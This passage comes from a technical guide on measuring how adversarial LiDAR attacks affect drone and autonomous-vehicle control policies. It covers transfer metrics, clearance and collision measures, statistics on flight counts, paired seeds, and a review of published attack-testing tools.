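| Return-minimising attack | Chosen by an attacker trained to lower the return of the whole flight |

If R is the average return in each condition, task transfer can be measured as

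T = (R_noise − R_classifier) / (R_noise − R_minimising)

Suppose the drone's return is 95 with noise, 80 under the classifier-directed attack and 35 under the return-minimising attack. T is then (95 − 80)/(95 − 35) = 0.25, so compared with noise, the classifier-directed attack lowers the return a quarter as much as the return-minimising attack does. The cosine between the two gradients predicts such a ratio only for a small change to one cloud, whereas T covers whole flights.

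A value above 1 means the return-minimising attacker needs more training, since it could have made the same changes as the classifier-directed attack. It's also worth training an attacker that is rewarded for crashes, because the lowest return may come from bad flying rather than crashes.

### Repeating the test

The researchers then train a second encoder, B, from different random weights, and train a separate policy for it. Comparing the two encoders separates network transfer from task transfer.

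| Attack built on | Tested on | What has to transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with encoder A | Policy with encoder A | Task |
| Policy with encoder A | Policy with encoder B | Network |
| Classifier with encoder A | Policy with encoder B | Both |

Another repeat of the test enforces the ray constraints, so the attacker can change only the distances along the LiDAR's rays. If most of the harm disappears, the original attack relied on changes that a laser can't produce.

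Each defence should be tested against a new attack designed for it, and also in flights without an attack. The simulator must include the defence's delay. In the closed-loop MirrorGuard tests, most points reached the driving software 0.13 seconds after their scan, but suspicious points took 0.73 seconds. A drone flying at 3 metres per second covers 2.2 metres in 0.73 seconds.

Researchers can also test a safety filter separately by giving it the errors that known attacks cause. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) does this with driving controllers.

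### What to measure

- **Label error** is the share of scans that the classifier labels wrongly.
- **Feature shift** is the distance between the encoder's features for the true and altered clouds, divided by the typical distance between successive clean scans.
- **Action change** is the difference between the commands for the two clouds, for example in degrees per second.
- **Return** uses rewards based on the drone's true position.
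- **Collision rate** is the share of flights that end in a crash.
- **Minimum clearance** is the shortest distance between the drone and any real obstacle during the flight.

At every step, the simulator has to calculate feature shift and action change from two clouds at the same position, one true and one altered. Comparing an attacked flight with a separate clean flight would mix the effect of the attack with the effect of a different position.

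Minimum clearance captures danger that the collision rate misses, since a drone that passes a tree at 5 centimetres and one that passes at 2 metres both count as collision-free. In the spoofing tests by Panda and colleagues, clearance changed more for the competing policies than for the adapted one, although the drones could still reach their goal.

Time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed, is useful for the same reason. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports closed-loop tests on simulated cars that share LiDAR data. An attack that shifted a stopped vehicle out of the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. The time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and in the worst case to 0.1.

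Tests should measure task completion as well as collisions, because a drone that never takes off has a collision rate of zero. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. It tests reinforcement-learning policies under random noise and changed dynamics rather than under attack, but the same definition works for attacks.

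Tests should report return and collisions separately. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) describes a drone simulation in which adversarial training gave a steadier number of conflicts than policy switching but a lower reward.

### Reading the results

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High label error, little action change, same collision rate | The policy doesn't rely on the features that determine the label |
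| Large action change, same collision rate and clearance | The drone corrects its course, or the attack acts at harmless moments |
| Same collision rate, much smaller clearance | The attack is dangerous, but the test has too few flights or too few obstacles to show it |
| Low label error, higher collision rate | A test or defence that only checks labels would miss the danger |
| Lower return, same collision rate | The attack causes detours or delays |
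| Attacks no worse than noise | The search for an attack is weak, or noise alone already does most of the possible harm |

Suppose the classifier-directed attack raises label error from 5% to 80%, while the collision rate stays at 2%. The policy may still be vulnerable to other attacks. If the action-directed attack raises the collision rate to 30% with the same budget, the policy is vulnerable and attacking the classifier failed to reveal it. If the return-minimising attack also leaves the rate at 2%, that is better evidence of robustness, though only within that budget and against that attacker.

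### How many flights?

If a drone crashes in a share p of its flights, the probability of n flights without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the crash rate at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Flights, all without a crash | Upper limit on the crash rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Fifty flights without a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate as high as about one in 17. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 flights without a crash, or 473 if one crashes. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends this calculation to any number of failures.

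The formula assumes that the flights are independent. The ten runs per condition in the MirrorGuard experiment differed only in when the software started, so they give little information about other roads. The limit also applies only to the attack used in the test, so three hundred safe flights under a weak attack put no limit on the crash rate under a stronger one.

Comparing two policies usually takes more flights than people expect. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which still left an 11% probability that the second was better.

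### Paired seeds and separate training runs

Using the same maps in every condition can reduce the number of flights needed. A seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, can fix the positions of the trees, the drone's starting point and the wind. The attack needs its own generator, because drawing random numbers from the shared one would change the wind later in the flight.

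Testing on the same maps with and without an attack can make the attack's effect easier to detect. Suppose a drone flies on 300 maps in each condition and crashes on 60 without the attack and 75 with it. If the two conditions used different maps, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time. If they used the same maps, the drone might have crashed on 58 maps both times, on 17 only under attack and on 2 only without it. If the attack made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would occur less than once in a thousand tests.

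*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses the same kind of count to compare robot policies, with confidence limits on the gains and losses. A policy passes if its success rate is no more than five percentage points below the reference policy's.

For measures such as return and clearance, Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula

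Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n)·Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the results with and without the change being tested, and n is the number of seeds. If both results vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, pairing is worth 1/(1 − ρ) times as many runs. A correlation of 0.5 doubles the effective number and one of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

Sharma measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy. The correlations may be lower for a drone, because one altered command can send it around the other side of a tree. If the correlation were negative, pairing would be worse than using separate maps.

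Testing one trained policy, even over a thousand flights, measures only that policy, because the same training program can produce a different policy when it starts from other random weights. The results should show each policy separately. If five training runs give crash rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 22%, the average is 6%, which isn't close to the rate of any of the five policies. Each policy should also be tested against several attackers, with the strongest chosen on maps that aren't part of the final test.

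Testing five policies under five conditions on 300 maps takes 7,500 flights. At 10 seconds each, that is about 21 hours of simulated flying, which is manageable because Xu's team ran 1,024 copies of its simulator at once. Computing the attacks would probably take longer than simulating the flights.

### What current tools measure

*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) offers a common interface for attacking LiDAR networks. A researcher connects a network through three functions, which return its description, its output and its gradient. The tool can then attack the network without installing the network's software.

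The table shows how much of its clean score each of two detectors kept on KITTI, a set of recorded street scenes. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections.

| Attack | SECOND | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| Move every point by up to 10 cm | 65% | 11% |
| Remove 1.5% of the points | 68% | 57% |
| Add 300 points and shift each by up to 0.7 m | 71% | 77% |

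Some attacks were evidently weaker than they could have been. SECOND kept 65% of its score when the added points could shift by 0.5 metres, but 71% when they could shift by 0.7 metres. Every change allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so a perfect search would have reduced the score at least as much under the larger limit.

On a network that labels every point in a street, the white-box attack lowered the IoU from 0.647 to 0.383, while a black-box attack with the same limit lowered it to 0.195. The white-box scores therefore overstate this network's robustness. The white-box attack was probably weaker because it took 40 steps, each one fortieth of the limit, so the change to a distance could reach the limit only if every step pushed it the same way.

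*Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) combines CARLA with simulators for traffic and for radio messages between vehicles. Driving software can connect to it, so a closed-loop test seems possible. But the published experiment attacked the SECOND detector on 3,000 recorded frames and measured only detection and the size of the changes. SECOND kept 73% of its score when points moved by up to 10 centimetres, 92% when 1% of points were removed and 78% when 300 points were added. LiDAR-SHIELD, which shares some authors, reports almost the same figures on a dataset with the same description, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

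*Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) tested six detectors on increasingly difficult changes to the point cloud, without using gradients. Level 1 moves random points in random directions, level 2 moves random points towards the object's centre, and level 5 adds or removes points on the object's outside. When the changes affected half of each object's points, the detectors kept about 75% of their clean score at level 2 and less than half at level 5.

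This shows that simple changes can do a lot of damage, but the levels allow points to move different distances. Level 1 moves a point by at most 1% of the diagonal of the object's box, or about 4.5 centimetres for a typical car. Level 2 can move it to the centre, so the larger effect may come from the distance as well as the direction. When the changes affected only a quarter of the points, some detectors did better at the higher levels than at level 3.

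*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that runs closed-loop tests in simulation, with hardware and with real vehicles. The platform includes five decision models trained by reinforcement learning, including PPO, and can record how often a human driver takes over. The perception models named in the paper use camera images, and the paper reports no robustness results.

| Tool | Closed loop? | Published results |
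|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-SHIELD | No | Detection and segmentation scores |
| Integrated simulator | Not in the published experiment | Detection scores |
| Hi-ALPS | No | Detection scores, missed and false objects |
| MetAdv | Yes | None on robustness |

Researchers could adapt LiDAR-SHIELD for the action-directed attack by making the gradient function return the gradient of the drone's command. The return-minimising attack would also need a simulator that moves the drone after every command, which the interface doesn't provide.
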